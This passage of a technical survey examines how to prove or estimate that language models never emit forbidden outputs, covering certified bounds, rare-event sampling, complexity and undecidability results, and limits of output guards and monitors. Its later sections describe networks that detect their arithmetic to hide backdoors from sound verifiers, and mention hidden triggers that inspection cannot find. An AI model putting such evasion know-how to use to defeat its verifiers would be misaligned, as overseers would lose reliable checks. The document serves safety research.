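The sampling verifier stopped as soon as it could label a prompt, which accounts for some of its looser bounds. But in 1,172 of the 1,500 toxicity checks, it used all 2,500 of its allotted runs without being able to label the prompt. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this task with less than a quarter of the runs, and on the code task it certified 1.2 times as many. On the email task the two methods gave similar results, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. A third method, which bounds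 violations from one side only, certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER and none as safe.

These results are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than for showing that failures are rare. A "safe" prompt can still lead to a toxic output almost one time in ten. In these experiments, the program could also discard up to 1 per cent of the next-token probability at each expansion. It counts that share as unresolved, so with these settings it could rarely prove that a failure has a probability as low as one in a million. The guarantee stops at the length limit, so it doesn't cover text that becomes toxic at the 33rd token.

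Long outputs are difficult to verify because they have many more prefixes. Suresh and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and verified only the answer. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

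Proofs about single prompts can also support a statistical claim about a whole distribution of prompts. Because the 300 prompts for each task were a random sample, Suresh and colleagues could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each model.

### Estimating rarer failures

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

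To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, drew answers x from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimate = average of [h(x) × (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe model)]

Here h(x) is 1 if another model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe model 1 time in 10, and the ratio is 1/1,000 for each harmful answer. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model would be harmful, and the estimate would be 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500 samples.

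In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be much too low if the unsafe model rarely produces the harmful answers that the original model would give. The smallest estimates, such as one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are also difficult to check because the reference values came from only 10,000 samples.

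Angell and colleagues also showed that the probability of a harmful answer can differ greatly between similar prompts. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one of the rewordings it was 19 per cent.

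Estimates for many prompts can help to forecast the worst of a larger number. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts for which q(p) is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, then:

probability that at least one has q(p) above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9 per cent of prompts have a risk of at most 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will have a higher risk. Such forecasts were accurate when the researchers randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups and used one to predict the other. This test was fairly easy, because rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups. The forecasts also assume that users do not search for bad prompts.

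Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different method to sample unusual outputs. They study a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and ask how often its text is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change using a rule that favours less readable text. They combine runs that favour such text to different degrees, then correct for this bias to estimate how often the original model would write such stories.

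### Rare outputs over random prompts

With greedy decoding, only the prompt is random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced low-probability estimation, the problem of estimating how often a random prompt makes a language model output a particular token.

They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random prompts, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled pieces of Python code. They drew each token in a prompt independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

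Two of the methods used importance sampling, this time over prompts:

- The first makes a token more likely at each position if it tends to raise the target's logit.
- The second changes one token of a prompt at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target logit, so it can discover combinations of tokens that work together.

The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity:

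- Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final hidden vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, and counts how often the target token would win.
- A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The decomposition turns 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target wins only if both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one prompt in 10,000. Among 65,536 prompts, each part would be extreme six or seven times, giving about 43 winning combinations. The estimate is 43 in 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. But two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If they were always extreme on the same prompts, the true probability would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

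Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate, which performs about as well as plain sampling here. The position-by-position method worked better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

### The ranking depends on the penalty for errors

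Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability π with this formula:

loss = π/e − ln(π/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone who needs an estimate would not have those probabilities.

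Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled prompts produced them. They therefore designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

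They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many hidden vectors and keeps those closest to making the model output the target token. It copies these with slight variations, then raises the threshold and repeats. If one vector in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

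The staged method samples from a distribution fitted to the hidden vectors, so it may draw vectors that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution.

All these experiments concern a single output token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could easily filter out one token, and that the more worrying behaviours involve long outputs or actions in the world.

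### The matching sampling principle

Importance sampling over prompts has to find prompts that make the model fail, which can be as hard as an attacker's task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid that search by estimating probabilities from a network's structure, as in its challenge on the 432-parameter AlgoZoo network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle.

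According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimation algorithm, and every choice of weights has an explanation that is at most proportional in length to the weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the algorithm should meet three conditions:

- it takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
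- it is mechanistic.

The first two describe what sampling already achieves. If ε is 0.01, for example, the algorithm has to be as accurate as 10,000 random runs in the time those runs take.

ARC illustrates "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose the structural analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0. An algorithm then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structural analysis suggests that other inputs would give the same output.

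The simplest version of the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average output over remainders in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every context. Another version requires that finding the explanation take no more computation, up to a constant factor, than training the network.

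The principle only requires algorithms to match the performance of sampling, but ARC expects them to do much better on highly structured networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

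### Random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of an ordinary layered network, which are set at random, to estimate its average output when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

If the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In deeper layers, the inputs follow a bell curve only approximately, so the algorithm tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, and tracking more of them takes longer but usually gives better accuracy in wide networks.

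Let n be the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. For a fixed depth and a mean squared error of about ε², the running times are proportional to:

- n²/ε² for sampling;
- n/ε² for the best version of the algorithm.

This makes the algorithm faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The proof assumes that the activations are polynomials and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but Wu and colleagues used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, for their main tests. With a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithm was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed setting did worse than sampling. Hilton notes that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing fewer operations, because the team hasn't optimised it for the hardware.

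The method is especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, it estimated how often a neuron's input exceeded 3, using about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would need. That many samples cannot reliably measure probabilities much below one in 5,695, but the method's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower.

These results do not extend to trained networks. Hilton explains that the algorithm starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular complex departures important. He suggests giving the algorithm advice about which ones to track and updating that advice at each step of training. *Competing with sampling* reports that the Alignment Research Center has made progress on trained two-layer networks, but a trained language model is much more complicated.

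### From a small average to "never"

A small average limits the risk of the worst prompt only if every prompt in the domain has some probability of being drawn. With N equally likely prompts:

largest q(p) ≤ N × (average of q(p))

Under greedy decoding, one failing prompt among N would make the average failure probability at least 1/N. A guaranteed upper bound below 1/N would therefore prove that none of the prompts produces the forbidden output. This threshold is about 0.024 per cent for a grammar with 4,096 prompts and about 10⁻⁴⁷ for all ten-token prompts in GPT-2's vocabulary.

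BEAVER's bounds are guaranteed, but each covers only one prompt. To bound the worst case over a domain of prompts, we would have to run it on every prompt in the domain. Suresh and colleagues report running it on 300 prompts in under 25 minutes. At that speed, 4,096 prompts would take less than six hours, and a billion would take more than a century.

Even a small, accurate estimate cannot replace a guaranteed bound. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that a random input gives it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If we allow only 256-bit inputs and the function behaves like a random one, about 37 per cent of the possible outputs never occur, yet the estimate for each of them is still 2⁻²⁵⁶.

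## How hard the general problem is

A language model with a fixed context window, finite-precision arithmetic and a fixed decoding rule has only finitely many prompts. Output exclusion is therefore decidable for such models, meaning that a single program can always finish with the right answer for any of them. The program can run the model on every prompt, although GPT-2 small has more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible prompts.

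This is still true under greedy decoding even if the output can go on forever. When the model sees only the most recent 1,024 tokens, those tokens determine the next one. There are finitely many combinations of 1,024 tokens, so the output must eventually return to an earlier combination and repeat from there. The program can stop once it has checked one full cycle.

The problem can be undecidable only if the prompt or the model's working memory can grow without limit. If both have fixed limits, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

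### A logical formula inside a small network

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by a reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. The known problem here is satisfiability. Take a formula whose variables can be 0 (false) or 1 (true):

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true.

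A single neuron can check a clause. If the literals a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

is 0 when at least one literal is 1, and 1 when all three are 0. So it is 0 exactly when the clause holds. Since "not x" has the value 1 − x, the three clauses become:

- ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- ReLU(x − y + z − 1)
- ReLU(x + y − z − 1)

The sum of these neurons, V, is the number of clauses that fail. Suppose the prompt is three tokens, each 0 or 1, and the network gives the forbidden token a logit of ½ and a harmless token a logit of V. Under greedy decoding, the network outputs the forbidden token only when V is 0. The prompt 1, 0, 0 satisfies every clause, so the network outputs the forbidden token. The prompt 0, 0, 0 violates the clause "x or y or z", so V is 1 and the network outputs the harmless token.

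Each of the three clauses rules out a different one of the eight possible prompts, which leaves five that produce the forbidden token. If we add the other five clauses that use all three variables, V is 1 on every prompt and output exclusion is true.

The same translation works for any formula, and proving exclusion for the resulting network means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with 300 variables and 1,300 clauses becomes a network with only 1,300 neurons but about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts. A fast method that could prove or refute exclusion for every network would also determine whether any formula is satisfiable, and nobody knows such a method.

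### What the reduction implies

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. The question "Does some prompt produce the forbidden token?" is in NP because the prompt is the proof. Output exclusion, the claim that no prompt produces the token, is in co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

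Feng and Stiller prove that output exclusion is co-NP-complete when prompts have a length limit and the model can be any program that runs in polynomial time. Their result also implies that, unless NP and co-NP are the same class, no proof format that a program can check quickly has a short proof for every true exclusion claim. Some proofs may therefore be too long to write down, as well as hard to find.

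Whether co-NP-complete problems have fast algorithms depends on the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has published a proof, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this conjecture as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long considered a warm-up for the full problem. It concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication, so proving it does not settle P versus NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of further unpublished results.

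If P equals NP, every co-NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, although that algorithm might be too slow to use. The results for prompts of unlimited length don't depend on whether P equals NP.

### Two attention layers are enough

Verification can be hard even when it is restricted from arbitrary programs to a simple architecture. Feng and Stiller prove that exclusion is co-NP-complete for transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer, and no multilayer perceptrons or normalization.

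Their proof encodes a different hard problem. Given some points, lines joining certain pairs of them, and a number K, the problem is to decide whether the points can be divided into two groups so that at least K lines run between the groups. Each free token in the prompt is 0 or 1 and places one point in a group. For each line, let z be the sum of the tokens for its two endpoints, which is 1 exactly when the endpoints are in different groups.

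Attention computes weighted averages, and a weighted average is a fraction whose denominator is a sum of weights. The construction chooses weights that make z part of the denominator, and relies on the expression:

−20 − 300/(z + 3) + 480/(z + 4)

This equals 0 when z is 0, 1 when z is 1, and 0 again when z is 2. The first layer computes the two fractions for each line, apart from small errors that the proof bounds. The second layer averages them, and the output layer compares the result with a threshold that depends on K. For a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between groups, so some prompts produce the forbidden token if K is 2, but none do if K is 3.

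In this construction, the gap between the logits shrinks only polynomially as the number of points grows, and the number of bits needed for the arithmetic grows only logarithmically. Using more precise hardware or requiring a modest safety margin would therefore not remove the difficulty.

### Exact probabilities add a counting problem

When the model samples its output, the corresponding claim is that the probability of a bad output, q(p), is at most some limit for every prompt p. This can be harder to decide, because checking each prompt is itself a counting problem.

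Suppose the prompt sets some of a formula's variables, and random choices during generation set the other 30. If the model produces the forbidden output exactly when the formula is true, q(p) is the share of the 2³⁰ random settings that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether q(p) exceeds one half can require checking whether exactly half of these roughly one billion settings satisfy it, or one more than half. Problems about whether a majority of random choices succeed form the class PP. Feng and Stiller show that the claim about all prompts is complete for co-NPᴾᴾ, which combines a search over prompts with a PP problem for each one.

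The difficulty depends on where the randomness enters. If the only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities the model has already computed, a program can read q(p) from the table, and the problem is again in co-NP. The counting problem arises when sampled tokens feed into later steps, as they do when a model writes a long answer. Feng and Stiller construct a transformer for which top-p sampling at every step is enough to create the counting problem.

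A large part of the difficulty comes from prompts for which q(p) is close to the limit. If we knew that q(p) was always at least five percentage points from the limit, fewer than 2,000 samples would be enough to tell, with 99.9 per cent confidence, whether a given prompt exceeds it, but we would still have to find the worst prompt.

### Prompts of any length

Exclusion stays decidable for prompts of any length if the model uses fixed-width arithmetic, which represents every number with the same limited number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and accept or reject it. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position vectors, so these must eventually repeat, and attention can make only a limited number of distinctions.

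However, deciding whether such an encoder accepts any input is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time, given a proof that may itself be exponentially long. The problem remains NEXPTIME-hard if we limit the input length but write the limit in binary. Ten binary digits can express a limit of about a thousand tokens and 40 about a trillion, so each extra digit doubles the length of the prompts we may need to consider. For a fixed window of 1,024 tokens, the notation doesn't change the amount of work.

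*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves an even higher complexity for transformers with unique hard attention, where each position attends only to the position with the highest score and a fixed rule breaks ties. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

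The general problem is hard because even the shortest input that a small transformer accepts can be very long. In one of the paper's examples, the input is a string of blocks, each containing a four-digit binary number, a letter and a separator. The model accepts the string only if the numbers count up from 0000 to 1111 and neighbouring letters follow a rule, so any accepted string must have 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, it would have about 23 million symbols, although the model would grow only modestly. The full construction nests such counters, so the shortest accepted string can be around 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long, where N measures the size of the problem. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

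A model with a context window of 1,024 tokens cannot take an input of 23 million tokens, so a counterexample of that length would not apply to it.

### When no algorithm can work

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. The same limit applies to a language model that can write unlimited intermediate steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a suitable encoding of relative positions can carry out any computation this way. A model could therefore simulate a given program step by step and write the forbidden token if the program halts. A method that always decided whether that token appears would solve Turing's problem, so whether such a model will produce the token is undecidable, even for a single prompt.

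The problem can also be undecidable for models that take no intermediate steps, if prompts can be any length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer with two softmax attention layers, whether it accepts at least one string. These transformers have no information about the order of the tokens, so they can only count them.

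Counting is enough to encode equations. Suppose that a prompt contains m copies of the letter a and n copies of the letter b, followed by one end marker. By attending equally to all positions, the first layer computes the proportion of each. For three a's and two b's, the proportions are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. To multiply a proportion by the share of b's, the model writes it at every position that holds a b, writes 0 everywhere else, and averages again. It can then test whether m² − 2n² = 1, because

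(3/6)² − 2(2/6)² − (1/6)² = 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0

and the model accepts this prompt in any order. If we change the 2 in the equation to 61 and require at least one b, the shortest accepted prompt has 1,992,473,029 tokens. A tester who tried every combination up to a billion tokens would find nothing.

A known method solves this equation, but no algorithm works for all polynomial equations. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, settling Hilbert's tenth problem. We can turn any polynomial equation into a set of quadratic ones by adding variables for the intermediate products, so two attention layers are always enough. It is still unknown whether the problem is decidable for a single softmax layer.

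The construction needs more precision as the prompt gets longer, because a fixed number of bits cannot represent the proportions in a long enough prompt. Bollig covers a similar undecidability result for recurrent networks, but that result does not apply to the ones in AlgZoo, which read sequences of a fixed length.

The table compares the main results. An algorithm that decides whether a bad prompt exists also decides exclusion if we reverse its answer, so the table does not separate the two questions.

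| Model | Prompts | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| any polynomial-time program, greedy decoding | limited length | co-NP-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| two global attention layers, one head each | a template with free bits | co-NP-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| any polynomial-time program, exact limit on probability | limited length | co-NPᴾᴾ-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| encoder with fixed-width arithmetic | any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
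| unique hard attention | any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| two softmax attention layers, growing precision | any length | undecidable | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| softmax attention with unlimited intermediate steps | one is enough | undecidable | *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* |

### An architecture with a fast exact method

Some transformers are easy to verify completely. Consider a model with one global attention head, which chooses between a forbidden token and a safe one. The head computes a weighted average, so the forbidden token's logit minus the safe token's has the form:

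β + A/B

Here β is a constant, B is the sum of the attention weights, and A is the sum of each weight multiplied by its value. Since B is positive, the forbidden token wins exactly when A + βB is positive. If bᵢ is the weight at position i and vᵢ is the value, this quantity is:

Σᵢ bᵢ(vᵢ + β)

Each position contributes a term that does not depend on the tokens at other positions. We can therefore find the worst prompt by choosing the token with the largest term at each position. If the total for that prompt is not positive, no prompt produces the forbidden token.

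For example, suppose β is −0.4. A token with weight 2 and value 0.5 contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2, while one with weight 1 and value 0.7 contributes 1 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the worst prompt uses the second token. With 32 tokens and 20 free positions, there are about 10³⁰ prompts, but a program only has to calculate 640 terms, one for each token at each position.

Feng and Stiller extend this method to models with local layers before the global head. In a local layer, each position sees only itself and a few tokens before it. After L layers with windows of w tokens, the term at each position depends on at most

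R = 1 + L(w − 1)

tokens. Two layers with windows of three give R = 5. The program moves through the prompt from left to right and records the largest total so far for every combination of the last R − 1 tokens. When R is 5, there are about a million such combinations for a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 6.4 × 10¹⁸ for GPT-2's. The method is therefore practical only for small vocabularies and short windows. Feng and Stiller also show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in R.

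Several small changes make the problem hard again. One is adding a third possible output token. The forbidden token may then have the highest logit only when a sum falls within a narrow interval, and finding a prompt that hits the interval can be hard. A verifier could still use the two-token method as a sound but incomplete test. If the same token has a higher logit than the forbidden one on every prompt, the forbidden token is excluded however many other tokens there are.

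Adding a second global head also makes exact verification hard, but the proof relies on logits that can be extremely close. If the logits are known never to be too close, a fast method exists for any fixed number of heads. A second global layer is a more serious obstacle because it combines summaries that already depend on the whole prompt. GPT-2 small has 12 global layers with 12 heads each, so it is well outside the tractable class.

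### Guards for policies about meaning

A developer who cannot prove that a model never produces a forbidden output can still filter its outputs. But filtering requires a program that recognises forbidden outputs, and for some policies no such program exists.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices, then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

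One direction of the proof is simple, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string w is forbidden. We try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces w, which must happen eventually. We then run the guard on that prompt and output to learn whether w is forbidden.

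A policy that forbids programs that would delete a certain file when run is undecidable. For any program P, we can write a second program that simulates P without deleting anything, then deletes the file if P halts. The policy forbids the second program exactly when P halts, so a guard that always judged programs correctly would solve Turing's halting problem.

Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions and decide the policy. So a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

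The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- If outputs have a length limit, there are finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists, at least as a table. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can construct the table for every limit.
- A finite automaton can enforce a ban on specific phrasings exactly, as in constrained decoding.
- If every program that the model writes must finish within a known number of steps, the guard can run it and see what it does.
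- A monitor can watch a program as it runs and stop it just before it deletes the file. This works if the monitor sees every action and can block any of them.
- A guard can block too much. For any probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like, although there may be no general way to construct it.

A monitor does not help if delivering a text with a forbidden meaning is itself the violation. It would have to determine whether the text has that meaning before releasing it, which is the guard's original problem.

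The theorem applies to promises that a system will never produce anything harmful, where "harmful" depends on what a text means or causes. It does not prevent excluding a particular string, which is a decidable policy, and it does not directly apply to deployed models, because they all have a length limit. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies against harmful output specify an acceptable error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker.

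### What the theorems imply for a trained network

The proofs of these results use models constructed to encode a hard problem. Like the theorems behind the alignment trilemma, the results therefore do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

The theorems also describe how the computation needed for verification grows with the size of the network. Because GPT-2 has a fixed size, they give no lower bound on the computation needed to check whether it can produce a certain token.

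Exclusion can be hard to decide even when a network's weights are fixed, as they are after training. Feng and Stiller construct a single fixed-weight transformer for which exclusion is co-NP-complete. Each prompt contains a formula and a proposed assignment of its variables. The model writes one token if the assignment satisfies the formula and another if it does not. The difficulty comes from the formula, which can be any length. Feng and Stiller have not shown that their theorems apply to any pretrained model.

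A capable language model may come close to the worst case without being specially built to do so. Suppose it can reliably follow an instruction to check an assignment against a Boolean formula and write a certain word if the assignment satisfies it. Proving that the model never writes that word for any assignment would be as hard as proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. So the more kinds of computation a model can perform on request, the more sets of prompts there are for which it is hard to prove that an output never occurs. A developer can avoid many of these by restricting the allowed prompts, for example to a grammar that produces no such tasks.

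Deliberate concealment is a separate problem, because under cryptographic assumptions a network can contain a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection would find.

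## Whether the proof holds of the program that runs

Proofs that use solvers or bound propagation usually assume the network computes with real numbers. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the results of its calculations, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which token a model writes, and one such change could make a claim of "never" false.

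### How the order of addition changes a token

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant binary digits. The float32 format has 24, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Adding the same three numbers in two orders gives different results:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216;
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

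Suppose this sum is the logit of token A, and token B has a logit of 0.5. Greedy decoding chooses B with the first order and A with the second, although the weights and prompt are the same.

Real logits rarely change this much, but a small change can reverse a near-tie. Language models often run in bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. If two logits are 12.0625 and 12, an error of one step in each can reverse their order.

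Users don't control the order of addition. Serving software groups requests from different users into batches, and GPU routines split long sums differently depending on batch size, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists other causes, including the choice of routine and the type of GPU.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions.

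| Format | Smallest change seen in the gap between the top two logits | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 |

In another float16 run, the top token changed at 62 positions, all with a gap below 0.05. A second run of the texts one by one changed nothing.

These changes are easy to miss. In a bfloat16 test with texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered the gap at more than half of the positions, but batches of 32 altered none. The changes accumulate because each new token depends on the earlier ones. When a model answered school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of its answers differed somewhere between single and batched runs.

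### A verdict that depended on batching

Enumeration avoids part of the problem by running the actual program, so its results already include the rounding. But the results hold only for the way the program was run. Feng and Stiller ran their 4,096 prompts for each secret both in batches of eight and one at a time. Of the 48 pairs of a fine-tuned model and a secret, 31 leaked in the batched run and 30 in the single-prompt run. The pair that changed leaked on exactly one prompt in the batched run.

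The batched run produced 2,489 leaks and the single-prompt run 2,485, but only 2,316 prompts leaked in both, and another 342 leaked in only one. For the unmodified models, about a third of the outputs differed between the two runs, although none leaked.

When the researchers repeated the single-prompt run in the same order and on the same devices, every output was identical. They did not test other prompt orders. Of the 18 pairs that never leaked in the single-prompt run, 17 also never leaked when the prompts were run in batches of eight. A service that uses other batch sizes would need further checks.

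### Guarantees that fail on real hardware

Researchers have known for years that rounding can break a verifier's guarantee. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented a method of searching for inputs that do this. *No Soundness in the Real World* went further and built networks that detect how a computer adds. One of its detector neurons computes:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω

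The sum includes 512 ones and a number ω so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, but starting with ω gives 0. The network can switch to wrong answers depending on the result.

A classifier of handwritten digits with a similar detector was right on 98.11 per cent of test images when a GPU processed them in batches of ten, but on 0.11 per cent when the same GPU and software library processed them one at a time. Eight verifiers that are sound for real-number arithmetic, some tested in several configurations, all missed the hidden behaviour in two of the networks. One network contained the neuron with 512 ones, which none of the eight computing environments tested triggered. The other detected the number format, and its backdoor worked as designed.

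Those networks were sabotaged, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined three ordinary image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier issued false certificates for all three, though those Murray found covered only changes to the image of at most about two millionths. A search at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

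Murray then added a million to every neuron in one classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 the large numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the running program classified differently.

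### What it costs to close the gap

A verifier that uses exact fractions makes no rounding errors of its own, but its proof is still about the exact network rather than the program that runs, as with Somani's circuit. Fractions are also slow. One calculation in Murray's work took tens of hours with exact fractions and 19.5 seconds in 64-bit arithmetic that kept track of rounding errors. A whole network could run in fractions if it used only addition, multiplication and ReLU. Ordinary softmax rules this out, because e raised to any fraction other than zero is irrational.

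A proof can instead allow for the rounding. *TAO* (2025) derives a limit on the error when a program adds n numbers one after another:

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. If a program adds 1,000 numbers in float32 and their absolute values total 100, the error is at most 0.006. In float16, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the error bound is about 95, which is too large to be useful. In bfloat16, the formula doesn't apply to a sum this long, because (n − 1)u is greater than 1.

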